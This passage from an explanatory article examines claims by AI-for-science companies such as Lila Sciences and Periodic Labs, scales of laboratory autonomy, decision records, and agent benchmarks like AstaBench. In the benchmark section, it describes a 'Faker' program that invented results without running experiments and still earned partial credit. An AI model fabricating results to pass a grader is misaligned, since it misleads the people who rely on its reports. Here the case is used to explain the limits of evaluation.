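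That is still Lila's latest closed round. On 3 June 2026 Bloomberg reported in *Lila Sciences Said in Talks for Funds at $8.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) that the company was in talks to raise about $2 billion, with Nvidia and California's public pension fund as the main investors. The expected valuation was about $8.5 billion before the new money, more than six times the figure of the previous October. Six months later the company was still in talks, according to a Reuters report relayed by Faisal (2026) in *Amazon Bets Up to $100 Million on Lila Sciences' AI Labs*. Calling Lila a $10 billion company means adding the $2 billion it hopes to raise to the $8.5 billion valuation it hopes to get.

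### Periodic Labs and a better superconductor

Periodic Labs announced a $300 million seed round on 30 September 2025. Liam Fedus, a co-creator of ChatGPT, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who led materials and chemistry research at Google DeepMind, founded the company earlier that year. Wilson Sonsini (2025), the company's law firm, describes Periodic's mission as automating scientific discovery.

Periodic plans to start with robotic powder synthesis, the kind of work the A-Lab does, which has become cheap and repeatable enough to do at high volume, according to Contrary Research's profile of the company. Language models can propose hypotheses, run quantum-mechanical calculations and interpret the results. Periodic wants to combine the two so that AI scientists run experiments from beginning to end. Its "north star" is to discover a high-temperature superconductor.

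A superconductor carries electricity with no resistance, but only below a certain temperature. The term "high-temperature" is misleading because physicists have used it since the 1980s for materials that still need severe cooling. Some of them work above −196°C, the boiling point of liquid nitrogen. Many such materials are already known, and finding one more would meet Periodic's aim if it were taken literally. When it launched, the company described a harder target, superconductors that work at higher temperatures than today's materials.

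Of the companies' promises, Periodic's superconductor goal comes closest to naming a Nobel-level discovery. The discoverers of the first high-temperature superconductors won the physics prize in 1987, a year after publishing. Such a discovery would also be fairly easy to check. In 2023 a South Korean team announced that a compound called LK-99 superconducted at room temperature, and within weeks other laboratories had traced the promising signs to an impurity. A usable test for Periodic would specify a temperature and require the material to work at ordinary pressure and other laboratories to reproduce the result.

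Periodic could succeed at this, but it has set no date after which it would count as having failed. If it has found nothing by 2040, its founders can truthfully say they are still looking.

Before the seed round, Bloomberg's sources expected Periodic Labs to be valued at $1 billion excluding the new money, according to SiliconANGLE's *Periodic Labs raises $300M to accelerate scientific research with AI* (2025). That implies about $1.3 billion including the $300 million raised. In May 2026, Forbes reported that Periodic was in advanced talks to raise at least $500 million at a $7.5 billion valuation, in a round led by a new investment vehicle called AMP. A headline on the news site gentic.news presented that valuation as already reached, but the seed round is the latest that Periodic is known to have closed.

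Nvidia has invested in both Lila and Periodic. It is a well-informed investor, but it also sells the chips that run AI models, so it stands to gain from a boom in AI laboratories whether or not they discover anything important. Its investment is therefore weaker evidence that the companies can keep their promises than the same sum would be from an investor that doesn't sell to AI laboratories.

### FutureHouse, Discovery Loop and Warp Sciences

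FutureHouse, a non-profit in San Francisco, made a more modest promise when it launched in late 2023. It described a ten-year mission to build "semi-autonomous" AIs for scientific research, so the promise falls due in about 2033. Sam Rodriques, the bioengineer who runs it, has personally made a bolder prediction, that AI will make a Nobel-worthy discovery by about 2030. In 2025 FutureHouse created a company, Edison Scientific, to sell its software agents, which read papers, analyse data and propose hypotheses. Edison raised a $70 million seed round that December. Edison can serve scientists who already have laboratories, so it needs less equipment than Lila or Periodic, but it depends on other people to run many of the experiments.

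Discovery Loop, which appeared in August 2026, is starting with machine-learning research. It needs no robots for this, because the experiments are programs that train or test models. If a small training run takes an hour, a system can complete 8,760 back to back in a year, while a materials laboratory that needs two days for each cycle can complete about 180. Machine-learning research could also produce very important work, as the research on neural networks honoured by the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics shows. But success there would be weak evidence that the same system could find a drug or a superconductor, because it would not have had to deal with physical problems such as contaminated samples. Large funding rounds for Discovery Loop were first reported as talks, and should not count as money raised without confirmation that a round closed.

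Warp Sciences promises much less than any of these. Kevin Weil, the former head of OpenAI's science unit, and three co-founders launched it publicly on 22 October 2026 with $215 million. *Ex-OpenAI science head Kevin Weil launches Warp Sciences with $215M* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its aim as an automated American laboratory for the drug chemistry that companies now send to China. It would make and test molecules for other firms' drugs. Investors valued it at $865 million, including the new investment, although it had about 20 employees and no disclosed product or customer, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Warp Sciences Raised $215 Million Before It Had a Product* (2026). An outsider could judge this promise fairly soon by asking drug companies whether they use the service and what it costs them.

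### The argument for owning a laboratory

Lila and Periodic both justify the expense of laboratories by arguing that AI models have already learned most of what they can from published text. Von Maltzahn grants that AI is mastering existing knowledge, but believes "there is more in the universe than what is on the internet". Training a model on every paper about batteries, for example, would not give it data on how a mixture that nobody has made will behave.

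The published record is also biased, because scientists seldom write up experiments that fail. Suppose chemists try 100 recipes for a new material and 10 of them work. They publish 9 of the successes and 3 of the 90 failures. A model trained on those papers gets 12 recipes, of which 75% worked, when the true rate was 10%. It will greatly overestimate how often new recipes work, and it will have learned little about what separates the recipes that work from those that fail. Training it on more papers of the same kind does not correct this.

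A laboratory can supply data that published papers lack, because it records every result, including the failures, and can use the same instruments and procedure each time. Published measurements often come from different equipment under conditions the papers only partly describe, so a model can't always distinguish differences between materials from differences in how they were measured.

Laboratory experiments are also a way to test the model's ideas, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation for almost anything but does not control the result of an experiment. Even very good predictions benefit from testing. Contrary Research's profile of Lila cites a January 2024 finding that AlphaFold's high-confidence predictions of protein structures had nearly twice the error rate of structures determined by experiment.

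Mathematics helps explain why the companies care so much about checking. Software can now verify a formal proof line by line, which gives an AI system a reliable signal of success. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, some with formal proofs. A few days later Fedus argued that AI should move to the laboratory next, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026). In chemistry and biology, experiments would have to do the checking, but they would be slower, more expensive and subject to some error.

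The last part of the argument is that the gains build on each other. Laboratory results improve the model, which then chooses experiments that produce more useful results. If each test costs $200 and 1% of tests succeed, a success costs $20,000. If the model learns enough to raise the rate to 5%, the cost falls to $4,000, and the same budget produces five times as many successes to learn from. Von Maltzahn goes further and argues that AI models cannot truly understand science until they can design, carry out and learn from real experiments, according to a profile of Lila published by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, which is Lila's main cloud provider.

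Each part of this is plausible, but the gains may not carry over from one subject to another. A model that has learned from 10,000 powder experiments should get better at choosing powders, though nobody has established that it would also get better at designing antibodies. Lila depends on such transfer more than Periodic does, because it promises a single kind of intelligence for the life, chemical and materials sciences. If little transfers, Lila could end up with several good specialist systems, which might make a successful business but would not be a general scientific superintelligence.

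Even if AI needs new data, each company may not need its own laboratory. On 7 October 2026 the research organisation Biohub, American government agencies and several companies announced a $1.8 billion effort to produce biological data for training AI, described in Biohub's *Open data for predictive AI models of biology* (2026). The US Department of Energy is to contribute more than $500 million over five years, and Google DeepMind, Isomorphic Labs and Meta a combined $300 million. Part of the total appears to be the value of data that the government had already paid for. The effort supports the companies' claim that existing data are inadequate, but the new data will be open to everyone, including competitors with no laboratory. A company with its own laboratory could still run a particular experiment its model proposed and have the result within days, which a shared dataset does not allow.

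### Furnaces, cells and animals

An obvious objection is that thinking was never the slowest part of much of science. Powders have to bake, cells have to divide, and animals have to age or fall ill. Suppose a 100-day project involves 40 days of planning and analysis and 60 days of physical work and waiting. An AI that did all the thinking instantly would cut the project to 60 days, making it about 1.7 times as fast. Making it ten times as fast would also require cutting the physical work and waiting from 60 days to 10.

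The companies reply that a laboratory can run many experiments in parallel. Lila's system tests several candidates at once and uses even the failures to choose the next set, according to 范 (2026) in *亞馬遜擬投1億美元 AI機器人找材料* ("Amazon plans to invest up to $100 million; AI robots look for materials"). Parallel testing works well when the candidates are independent. If 1,000 recipes each need a day in a furnace, one furnace takes almost three years and 100 furnaces take ten days.

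Running experiments in parallel helps less when each round depends on the one before. If a round of baking takes at least a day, 20 rounds take at least 20 days, however many furnaces the laboratory has. If each round is a six-week study in mice, 20 rounds take more than two years. The main way to save time is then to need fewer rounds, which a better model is supposed to make possible. If it reached the same answer in five rounds, the mouse studies would take 30 weeks. The companies' case in biology therefore depends mostly on how well their models choose experiments, and less on how many robots they own.

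A company can also choose subjects where the physical work is quick. Periodic's powders are a sensible choice for this reason, and Discovery Loop's programs are even quicker. Contrary Research claims only that the new tools remove the human bottleneck from "some kinds of scientific research", which is easier to defend than a claim about science in general.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepted much of the objection in a 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wrote that cells and animals run at a fixed speed and that some of the delay may be unavoidable. He still expected powerful AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, partly because it would invent methods and instruments that reveal more in each experiment. Faster DNA sequencing is one precedent, since it greatly increased how much biologists could learn in a week. But his argument assumes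 that AI will make a string of important inventions, so it isn't independent evidence that AI will make important discoveries.

Drug development has been a discouraging example so far. Axios, quoting the Financial Times, reported in September 2025 that few AI-discovered drugs had reached late-stage trials and regulators had approved none, although more than ten years, the average time to develop a medicine, had passed. Many of the companies had promised to reduce the industry's failure rate, but their own early trials failed. Investors are still funding such companies. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company led by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, raised $2.1 billion in 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

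Von Maltzahn's explanation is that the earlier companies searched decades of existing research for discoveries that were not there. This supports the case for owning a laboratory, in which his company, Lila, has a financial interest. Another explanation is that drugs often fail because human bodies respond differently from cells and mice. If that is the main reason, Lila's factories will help less than he suggests, because they will produce no data from patients. It will take years of human trials to tell which explanation is right. If von Maltzahn's is, drug candidates that begin in autonomous laboratories should fail less often in those trials than the earlier AI companies' candidates did.

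### What customers and governments now promise

On 1 December 2026, Amazon announced Amazon Discovery Labs, a programme under which it will spend up to $100 million on research in which its own teams use Lila's AI and robots. Amazon has a ceiling but no minimum commitment. The money pays for research, so it is separate from the funding round that Lila has been discussing. The programme starts with nine projects, an average of at most about $11 million each.

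The projects cover four kinds of problem, Newsroom America reported in *Amazon Launches Discovery Labs With $100 Million Push to Find New Materials* (2026). Amazon wants more energy-efficient cooling for its data centres, lower-carbon fuels for aircraft and heavy transport, packaging coatings that seal with heat, and a way to fix the tiny material flaws that cause errors in quantum computers. Amazon's scientists set the questions, and Lila's AI and robots pursue them in a closed loop. Because people choose the problems, the work corresponds to Level 4 on Fox and Martens's scale, though von Maltzahn described it as a chance to demonstrate "autonomous scientific discovery".

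The most useful part of Amazon's announcement is its rule that a material "only counts as a discovery when it works in the real world". A coolant, for instance, has to stay stable at the scale of a full data centre. Materials often pass a laboratory test and then prove too expensive, wear out too quickly, or are impossible to make in quantity. The rule is stricter than the standard in most scientific papers, and it is hard to satisfy with a clever simulation.

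Amazon's test is still the wrong rule for judging a Nobel-level discovery. The first high-temperature superconductors were brittle ceramics that nobody could easily make into wire, so they would have failed the test in the year their discoverers won the prize. A well-known chemical that cooled servers better could pass, because the rule does not require a discovery to be new. It also does not require the machine to have made the important choices.

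Outsiders may also find it hard to see the results. 范 reports that Amazon will own the intellectual property, while Faisal describes ownership through a perpetual licence, which would ordinarily mean a right to use something that still belongs to someone else. Both cite Reuters. On either account, Amazon has little reason to publish its failures. If it announces two successful materials in 2029, the success rate will depend on whether they came from the original nine projects or from 90. Amazon has given no date for the first results, but AWS expects other companies to be able to start using the system in the second half of 2027. That promise is easy to check, but keeping it would show only that the product is available, not that it discovers anything.

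Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, now also has a biology laboratory, where it can test its models' ideas on real cells and molecules, as Lila does. Amodei's forecast for biology remains the most ambitious promise connected with the company, but it has no fixed deadline. The 5 to 10 years begin when sufficiently powerful AI arrives, and people can disagree about whether that has happened. Nobody can observe whether the progress would otherwise have taken "50 to 100 years" either, because that depends on what biologists would have done without the AI.

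The United States government has made the broadest promise. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025, and the Department of Energy runs it. The mission aims to use AI to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade, by about the end of 2035. That requires growth of roughly 7.2% a year. Nvidia committed $1 billion to American science over five years in connection with the mission, as Constantin reported in *Nvidia commits $1 billion to US science over five years* (2026).

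Whether the government meets its goal of doubling productivity will depend on how it measures productivity, which is output divided by its cost. If output means published papers, a field that produces 1,000 papers for $1 billion would meet the goal by producing 2,000 for the same money. AI could achieve that by making papers quicker to write, with no increase in discoveries. If output means approved medicines, the deadline is too early, because a drug whose development begins in 2030 may not reach patients until about 2040. The government would need to choose a measure and publish the starting figure now, since anyone who chooses in 2035 can pick whichever measure has doubled. Even then, meeting the goal would be weak evidence of autonomy, because scientists could double their output with AI that only followed instructions.

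### The promises compared

The table below lists the main promises. In most of them, either the date is missing or nobody has defined success.

| Who | When | What they promised | Date due | Could an outsider tell? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | 2023 | Semi-autonomous AIs for scientific research | About 2033 | Partly; "semi-autonomous" is a low bar and needs a definition |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | October 2024 | 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 | 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives | No; the starting point and the comparison are both disputable |
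| Lila Sciences | March 2025 | AI that can conduct every step of the scientific method, and in time scientific superintelligence | None | Not until Lila says which people the AI must outdo, and at what |
| Periodic Labs | September 2025 | AI scientists that run their own laboratories and find a better high-temperature superconductor | None | Yes, if it succeeds and other laboratories repeat the result; it cannot be shown to have failed |
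| US Genesis Mission | November 2025 | Double the productivity and impact of American research | About 2035 | Only if the government fixes a measure and a starting figure |
| Discovery Loop | August 2026 | Automated research, beginning with machine learning | None known | Partly; others can rerun a published program, but "automated" needs a definition |
| Warp Sciences | October 2026 | An automated American laboratory for drug chemistry | None known | Yes, from its customers, prices and delivery times |
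| Amazon Discovery Labs | December 2026 | New materials that work in real use | None | Only if Amazon publishes its tests, including the failures |
| AWS | December 2026 | Access to the Discovery Labs system for other companies | Second half of 2027 | Yes |

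## Measuring how much of a discovery the machine made

One way to start checking whether a machine made a discovery on its own is to ask who made each choice along the way. Companies rarely volunteer this information, and calling a project autonomous, as Lila did with its work for Amazon, does not show who made the choices.

### How to audit a project

The main tool is a decision record, which lists the choices in a research project and who or what made each one. A choice belongs on the list if a different option would have changed what the project tested or concluded. The list begins with the choice of question and ends with the decision to announce a result. It also includes choices people made while building the system, such as which databases it would search, because these limit what it can find.

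Each choice is marked as made by a person, by the machine, or by the machine with a person's approval. The third mark also needs a count of the machine's proposals that the person turned down. If a chemist approves all 20 experiments that a system proposes, the machine effectively chose them, but if the chemist picks only one, the chemist made the choice from the machine's options.

The record should also include abandoned projects. If a system completes 50 projects and its owners publish the one that looks important, the machine may have done all the work on that project, but people recognised which result was the discovery. A scientist working alone would have had to do that as well.

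The auditor then counts how many times people stepped in while the project was running. It helps to count physical tasks, such as refilling a bottle, separately from changes to the research, such as correcting the code, throwing out a reading or narrowing the goal.

The last measurement is how long the system ran without human help. Volk and Abolhasani (2024), in *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs*, recommend that laboratories report assisted and unassisted running times separately, and distinguish what they have demonstrated from what should be possible in theory. In their own laboratory, a droplet reactor could run for a month without stopping or cleaning, but one of its ingredients spoiled within two days, so its unassisted running time was two days and its assisted time up to a month. A 30-day run would need about 15 fresh batches of that ingredient. If each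 took an hour to prepare, 15 hours of human work would keep the reactor running for 720 hours instead of 48.

Adam's builders explain in *On the formalization and reuse of scientific research* that software controls everything a robot scientist does and can log it, which produces much of a decision record automatically. Because the log starts only when the machine does, somebody has to record separately what people decided beforehand.

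### Why a single percentage misleads

The machine's share of all the choices in the record is an unreliable score because it depends on how the auditor counts them. Suppose people make two choices, to look for a better battery electrolyte and to search one family of compounds, and a machine then chooses 498 recipes to test. The machine made 498 of the 500 choices, or 99.6%. If the auditor counts the proportions, temperature and baking time of each recipe as separate choices, the machine's share of the same project rises to 99.9%.

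The count also treats every choice as equally valuable. A better measure of a choice's value is how far the chance of success would have fallen if the choice had been random. Suppose the electrolyte project had a 20% chance of success. With random recipes from the same family of compounds, the chance would have been 10%. With the machine choosing recipes from a random family, it would have been 1%. The machine's 498 choices together doubled the chance of success, while the single choice of family multiplied it by 20.

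Outsiders will seldom have such numbers, but a developer could estimate some of them by rerunning the system without the human choice. If the system is told only to improve batteries and still picks the same family of compounds, the human choice added little. People supplied most of the discovery if the system instead pursues chemistry with no prospect of working.

### What the published scales measure

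Researchers have published several scales for rating a laboratory's autonomy, many of them adapted from the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. *Levels of autonomy in synthetic biology engineering* compares the investigator to a driver and the laboratory's equipment to a vehicle heading for an intended goal. The comparison works well for the routine parts of research, but even a fully self-driving car relies on its passengers to choose the destination, and deciding what to investigate is a large part of scientific work.

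Tobias and Wahab (2025), in *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories*, describe two scales for rating such laboratories. On the simpler one, a Level 3 laboratory runs cycles of experiments and interprets routine results, and a Level 4 laboratory also revises its hypotheses. At Level 5, which they say no laboratory has reached, people set only high-level goals. The other scale rates hardware and software separately. They consider the software rating more important, because laboratory robots almost never do anything a person could not.

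| Scale | What the levels depend on | Top level | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler scale in Tobias and Wahab | How many steps of the scientific method the machine performs | The machine runs whole projects towards a high-level goal | Who chose the goal, and how often people rescue the machine |
| Hardware and software scale in Tobias and Wahab | How much the robots do, and whether people or computers set the range of the search and pick experiments | The computer sets the range, and people only restock, reset and maintain the laboratory | Who chose the goal, and how much restocking and maintenance it takes |
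| Volk and Abolhasani | How much people have to do between one experiment and the next | The machine defines and pursues its own objectives | Choices that people made while building the system |
| Fox and Martens | Who runs the equipment, picks experiments and forms hypotheses | The machine also forms hypotheses and interprets results | Who chose the field, and how often people rescue the machine |

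Only Volk and Abolhasani's scale requires a platform to choose its own objective to reach the top level. They wrote in 2024 that no platform had reached that level.

The same machine can also get different ratings on different scales. In 2020 chemists reported a robot that moved around an ordinary laboratory and used its instruments. It carried out 688 experiments in eight days and found better catalysts for making hydrogen from water. Tobias and Wahab place it at Level 3. *Cross-disciplinary perspectives on the potential for artificial intelligence across chemistry*, which uses a similar five-level scale, gives it as an example of the fourth level.

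A level also doesn't show how often things go wrong. Tobias and Wahab's Level 3 allows people to step in when something unusual happens, so a laboratory that needs help every night can have the same level as one that needs it once a year.

### Auditing Adam and Eve

Adam's task was to find the genes that make certain enzymes in baker's yeast. Biologists knew that yeast must contain these enzymes, because it carries out the reactions they speed up, but had not identified the genes. According to Sparkes and colleagues, Adam's builders gave it a logical model of yeast metabolism, a database of genes and enzymes, and standard programs for comparing gene sequences. When the model contained an enzyme with no known gene, Adam searched for yeast genes resembling those that make the same enzyme in other species. Its hypotheses were that these yeast genes make the enzyme.

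To test a hypothesis, Adam grew yeast that lacked the suspected gene. If the gene encodes an enzyme that the cell needs to produce a certain nutrient, yeast without the gene should grow poorly and recover when the robot adds the nutrient. Adam compared growth under different conditions to decide which hypotheses to keep.

The builders finished assembling Adam's hardware at the end of 2005, so the 2004 study of amino-acid genes used an earlier set-up. *Representation of research hypotheses* lists Adam's equipment, including a freezer, three incubators, three liquid-handling machines and three robotic arms. Adam could start about 1,000 new experiments and make more than 200,000 observations a day. In 2009 the team reported that Adam had formed and tested 20 hypotheses about the genes for 13 enzymes, and that its experiments supported 12 hypotheses that had no earlier evidence. People then confirmed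 its conclusions by hand.

Eve, whose builders reported on it in 2015, looked for drugs against malaria and other tropical diseases. It could test more than 10,000 compounds a day, but it was designed to avoid testing a whole library. It tested some of the compounds, learned which chemical structures tended to work, and used that to choose what to test next. Its best-known finding was that TNP-470, a compound researchers had developed against cancer, blocks an enzyme that a malaria parasite needs. People chose the diseases and the compound library, and engineered the yeast cells in which Eve ran its tests.

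The table below gives a short decision record for both machines and for Coscientist, a later system built on a language model.

| Choice or task | Adam | Eve | Coscientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | People | People | People |
| Background knowledge | People chose the model and database | People chose the compounds and tests | Machine searched the web and manuals |
| Method of forming hypotheses or plans | People | People | Machine, using tools that people connected |
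| Particular hypotheses or plans | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Next experiment | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Physical work | Robots | Robots | Robots, with people moving plates |
| Refilling and repair | People | People | People |
| Final confirmation | People | People | People |

Kitano's verdict that Adam and Eve were "highly automated, but not autonomous" fits the record on the question and the method, which people chose. But Adam selected the candidate genes and each next experiment without human direction. Tobias and Wahab place both machines at Level 4, which they compare to a skilled laboratory assistant. They largely agree with Kitano about what the machines did, but they give more weight to who carried out the cycle of hypothesis and experiment, while Kitano gives more to who set the problem.

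Counting choices would overwhelmingly favour the machines. If people made 20 important choices in setting Adam up and Adam then chose 1,000 experiments in a day, the machine's share would already be 98%. The 2004 study gives better evidence of how much the machine contributed to the search, because it found that choosing experiments at random cost a hundred times as much. Nobody ran a similar test for the choice of question, which would have meant letting the robot pick a subject.

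Published accounts tend to mention human help only in passing. *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design* says that Adam ran its cycle without human intervention, and adds in brackets that people maintained the equipment and replenished the supplies. This is a fair description of who did the thinking, but it leaves out how much work the upkeep took, which could have been anything from an hour a week to a technician's full-time job.

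Gabe Gomes and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University reported on Coscientist in 2023. They asked it, in ordinary language, to carry out two kinds of reaction that join carbon atoms. It searched the internet for suitable conditions, chose the ingredients, calculated the quantities, and wrote the code for a robot that handles liquids. People carried the plates of samples between instruments, but the team said these people made no decisions along the way. Coscientist needed more physical help than Adam, but people had to prepare much less of the subject matter for it. Chemists had been using both kinds of reaction for decades, so the experiment showed flexible planning rather than a discovery.

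### From single steps to whole projects

A decision record shows what a machine did in one project, usually a successful one. To learn how often machines can finish a project unaided, researchers have to give them many projects and count the failures. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) tested 57 agents, which are AI systems that can use tools and carry out a series of actions, on more than 2,400 problems. The work was done at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. The hardest problems were complete projects in AI and language research. An agent received a question and detailed instructions for investigating it, and had to write the code, run the experiment, analyse the data and produce a report.

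Each project had a list of required steps, typically 10 to 15, and a language model judged whether the report, code and data together showed that the agent had done each one. The best agents completed about 70% of the steps. Many did far worse, and one built on GPT-4o completed less than 2%. The researchers also tested a program called Faker, which invented its results without running any experiments. It got credit for 39% of the steps on the easier set of projects and 25% on the harder set, so plausible writing may account for part of any score.

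Agents rarely completed whole projects. Scientific American's *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?* reported that success fell from about 70% on specific tasks to 1% on whole projects. Bragg and colleagues' paper gives slightly higher figures. Its two leading specialist agents completed between 0 and 5% of the projects, or at most two of the 40 in each set. The 1% may come from an early draft, since Ai2 says in its *AstaBench* (2025) announcement that it no longer maintains the original preprint and corrects only the later version.

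The gap between 70% and 1% is about what we would expect if success on one step has no bearing on the others. If each step succeeds with probability p, the chance that n steps all succeed is then p<sup>n</sup>. For 13 steps at 70%, this is 0.7<sup>13</sup>, or about 1%. To have an even chance of finishing all 13 steps, an agent would need to succeed at each one about 95% of the time.

| Chance of success on each step | Chance of completing all 13 |
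|---|---|
| 70% | 1% |
| 82% | 8% |
| 90% | 25% |
| 95% | 51% |
| 99% | 88% |

Progress can therefore look slow for a long time and then fast. Raising the reliability of each step from 70% to 82% adds seven percentage points to the chance of finishing, while raising it from 90% to 99% adds more than 60.

Real steps are not independent, however, because projects differ in difficulty and failures cluster in the hard ones. Suppose an agent succeeds on 95% of the steps in easy projects and 45% in hard ones, and half the projects are easy. Its average is still 70%, but it finishes about 26% of all 13-step projects, because it finishes about half of the easy ones. An agent that notices its mistakes can also try again. If it detects every failure and its second attempt also has a 70% chance of success, its success rate on each step rises to 91%, and it completes all 13 steps 29% of the time. Unnoticed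 mistakes are more dangerous, since every later step may rest on a false result.

In *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Qiushi Engine, a research system from Zhejiang University in China, on the 40 harder projects. One project, on extracting information about medicines from clinical text, shows how one failure can lead to others. It called for two particular language models that the system could not access, and the system then missed six of the 13 required steps, including the comparison between the models and the statistical tests.

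Qiushi Engine completed 82.1% of the steps and four of the 40 projects, or 10%. If steps succeeded independently, the expected rate would be about 8%, so the simple arithmetic still gives a good estimate for the whole set. With only 40 projects, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 23%. The average project took almost ten hours and cost about $15. The system most often fell short on repeating experiments and on statistical support, which caused losses in 16 projects.

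This is a considerable improvement in a year, and probably larger than it looks, because the marking has apparently become stricter. Asta Panda, one of the best agents of 2025, scored 68.2% in the original paper but 56.5% on the leaderboard in September 2026. The next-best score after Qiushi Engine's was 65.5%.

The Qiushi team's account also shows why a decision record is useful. In each of the 40 runs, a person chose which of four modes the system would use, such as coding or discovery. Average scores in the three main modes were nearly the same, so the choice probably made little difference, but it was still a human decision.

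An agent can also complete a project without discovering anything. In one of the four perfect projects, the agent built a model for recognising emotions in dialogue that scored between 0 and 0.066 out of 1. The agent reported the poor result honestly and met all 12 requirements. Bragg and colleagues acknowledge that their detailed instructions only weakly test an agent's ability to think of ideas and plan. An agent could score 100% even if people chose every question.

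Newer models do better on other tests of scientific work. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* consists of 70 tasks that scientists took from their own research. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, both released in September 2026, completed 68.1% and 63.3% of them. When the test came out earlier that year, Claude Fable 5 did best on the mathematical tasks, completing a third of those, according to Terminal-Bench. These rates count only whole tasks completed, though a task may cover only part of a project. The September models are also newer than those behind the other leading entries on Ai2's leaderboard, so the best systems at the end of 2026 could probably finish more than 10% of Ai2's projects.

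Biology remains harder on one such test, in which Edison Scientific gives agents the raw data from published papers and asks them to rebuild the analyses. Software then compares the results with the originals. The best average score by October 2026 was 0.523 out of 1, from a version of Gemini 4. All these tests take place on computers, where a failed experiment wastes only a few minutes.

### Repair, refilling and rescue

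Physical laboratories need people in ways that papers seldom describe. Students fix the A-Lab's jams and spills remotely, and the lab also needs people when an ingredient runs out, Sisson reported in June 2026. Long before the experiments, the team led by Gerbrand Ceder fitted one commercial machine with a fake finger to start it, because the lab's robots could not operate the machine.

People at the A-Lab also set the direction of research and decide what to test next, while an AI agent interprets results and proposes experiments. A decision record would mark the direction as decided by a person and many of the experiments as decided by a machine with approval. Tobias and Wahab's Level 4 rating for the A-Lab does not show this division of labour.

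Even very reliable robots will often need human help if they run enough experiments. Suppose a laboratory runs 200 experiments a night, and each has a 0.5% chance of causing a fault that stops everything. The chance of a night without a stoppage is 0.995<sup>200</sup>, or 37%, so somebody will get an alert on almost two nights in three. For 95% of nights to pass without a stoppage, the fault rate has to fall to about one in 3,900 experiments.

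The people who do this work are expensive, and they are hard to find because few people have skills in laboratory science, software and engineering. Fox and Martens advise institutions to budget for these specialists and for annual service contracts, which often cost a substantial fraction of the price of the equipment. They add that a well-run laboratory at Level 2 may be more useful than a fragile one at Level 4.

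AI may take over some of the engineering. *Self-Building Labs*, by Bai, Zhao and colleagues, describes a 2026 project in which AI agents developed the controls and robot skills that a laboratory lacked, work that usually requires specialist engineers. The agents built digital models of the equipment, practised operations in simulation, and refined them on the real machines. In one experiment, the system made quantum dots, tiny crystals that glow when light strikes them, in 96 small wells. The procedure had 19 robotic stages and included eight hours at 60°C.

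Researchers still set the goals and approved the plans. Bai and colleagues show that agents can extend a laboratory, but they leave for future work whether reusing these skills reduces engineering effort and human intervention.

### Technicians, funders and a fair standard

Human scientists also rely on technicians to prepare their samples, engineers to repair their instruments, and funders to pay for the work and often to decide which subjects to fund, but they still get credit for their discoveries. *Levels of autonomy in synthetic biology engineering* applies the same reasoning to machines, arguing that relying on outside supplies and instruments does not "disrupt the notion of autonomy".

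This is a good reply to anyone who would disqualify a machine for needing repairs, but it does not cover helpers who influence what the research finds. One way to identify them is to imagine replacing each helper with an equally skilled stranger who does not know the project's purpose. The stranger could free a jammed rack or prepare a fresh chemical without affecting the result, but a student who decides that a strange reading is worth following up has contributed to the discovery.

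Whether funders take part in the research depends on how much they specify. A funder who pays for research on better batteries leaves the scientist to find a promising question, but one who names the compounds to mix has joined the research. Similarly, safety reviewers who only block dangerous experiments do what ethics committees do for human scientists, but those who approve the experiments that look most promising are helping to direct the search.

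A doctoral student whose supervisor supplies the question can still deserve credit for a discovery, and so can a machine in the same position. Adam is a reasonable example, within a very narrow subject. But few people would call that student fully independent, and a company that promises fully autonomous discovery is promising the equivalent of a fully independent scientist. The computer scientist Yolanda Gil told Scientific American that an AI scientist would have to decide which questions to answer, which experiments to run and which data to analyse.

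The fair standard is therefore the one we apply to the head of a human laboratory. People may provide money, equipment, supplies, repairs and a broad brief such as "improve batteries", but the machine has to choose the specific question, come up with the decisive idea and work out what the results mean. This is stricter than Kitano's version of the challenge, which allows human experts to serve as parts of the system. If a developer won't say who did one of these things, outsiders should assume that a person did, because the developer could easily publish a favourable record.

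Repairs and refilling take no credit away from the machine, but they still belong in the record because they affect how far a company can expand. If one engineer can look after five laboratories, a company would need 200 engineers to run 1,000.

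## Checking that a result is true, new and of Nobel weight

A decision record can show that a machine chose its own experiments, but the result may still be wrong, or chemists may have published it decades ago. The best evidence that a result is true is that outsiders can repeat it, preferably by a method that would not repeat any mistake in the original, and the best evidence that it is new is a thorough search that finds no earlier report. People who know the field have to judge its importance, which may take them years. It makes sense to leave that judgement until last, because there is no need to assess the importance of a false result.

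### The A-Lab's 41 materials

The A-Lab, the robotic powder laboratory in Berkeley, shows how hard it can be to establish that a result is true and new. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, from a list of 58 targets. The team chose targets that calculations predicted to be stable and that did not appear in the main catalogue of known inorganic crystals.

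Software trained on published recipes proposed up to five recipes for each target. Robots made and scanned the samples, and other software interpreted the scans. The lab counted a success when the target appeared to make up more than half of the sample. If the first recipes failed, the lab designed others based on how the ingredients had reacted. It counted 41 successes, a rate of 71%. Two more targets succeeded after people reground and reheated the samples by hand, bringing the total to 43.

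Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, soon objected on social media, and Leslie Schoop of Princeton University asked him to work with her on a full analysis, according to Chemistry World (2024). Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, went through all 43 compounds with them and concluded that none was new.

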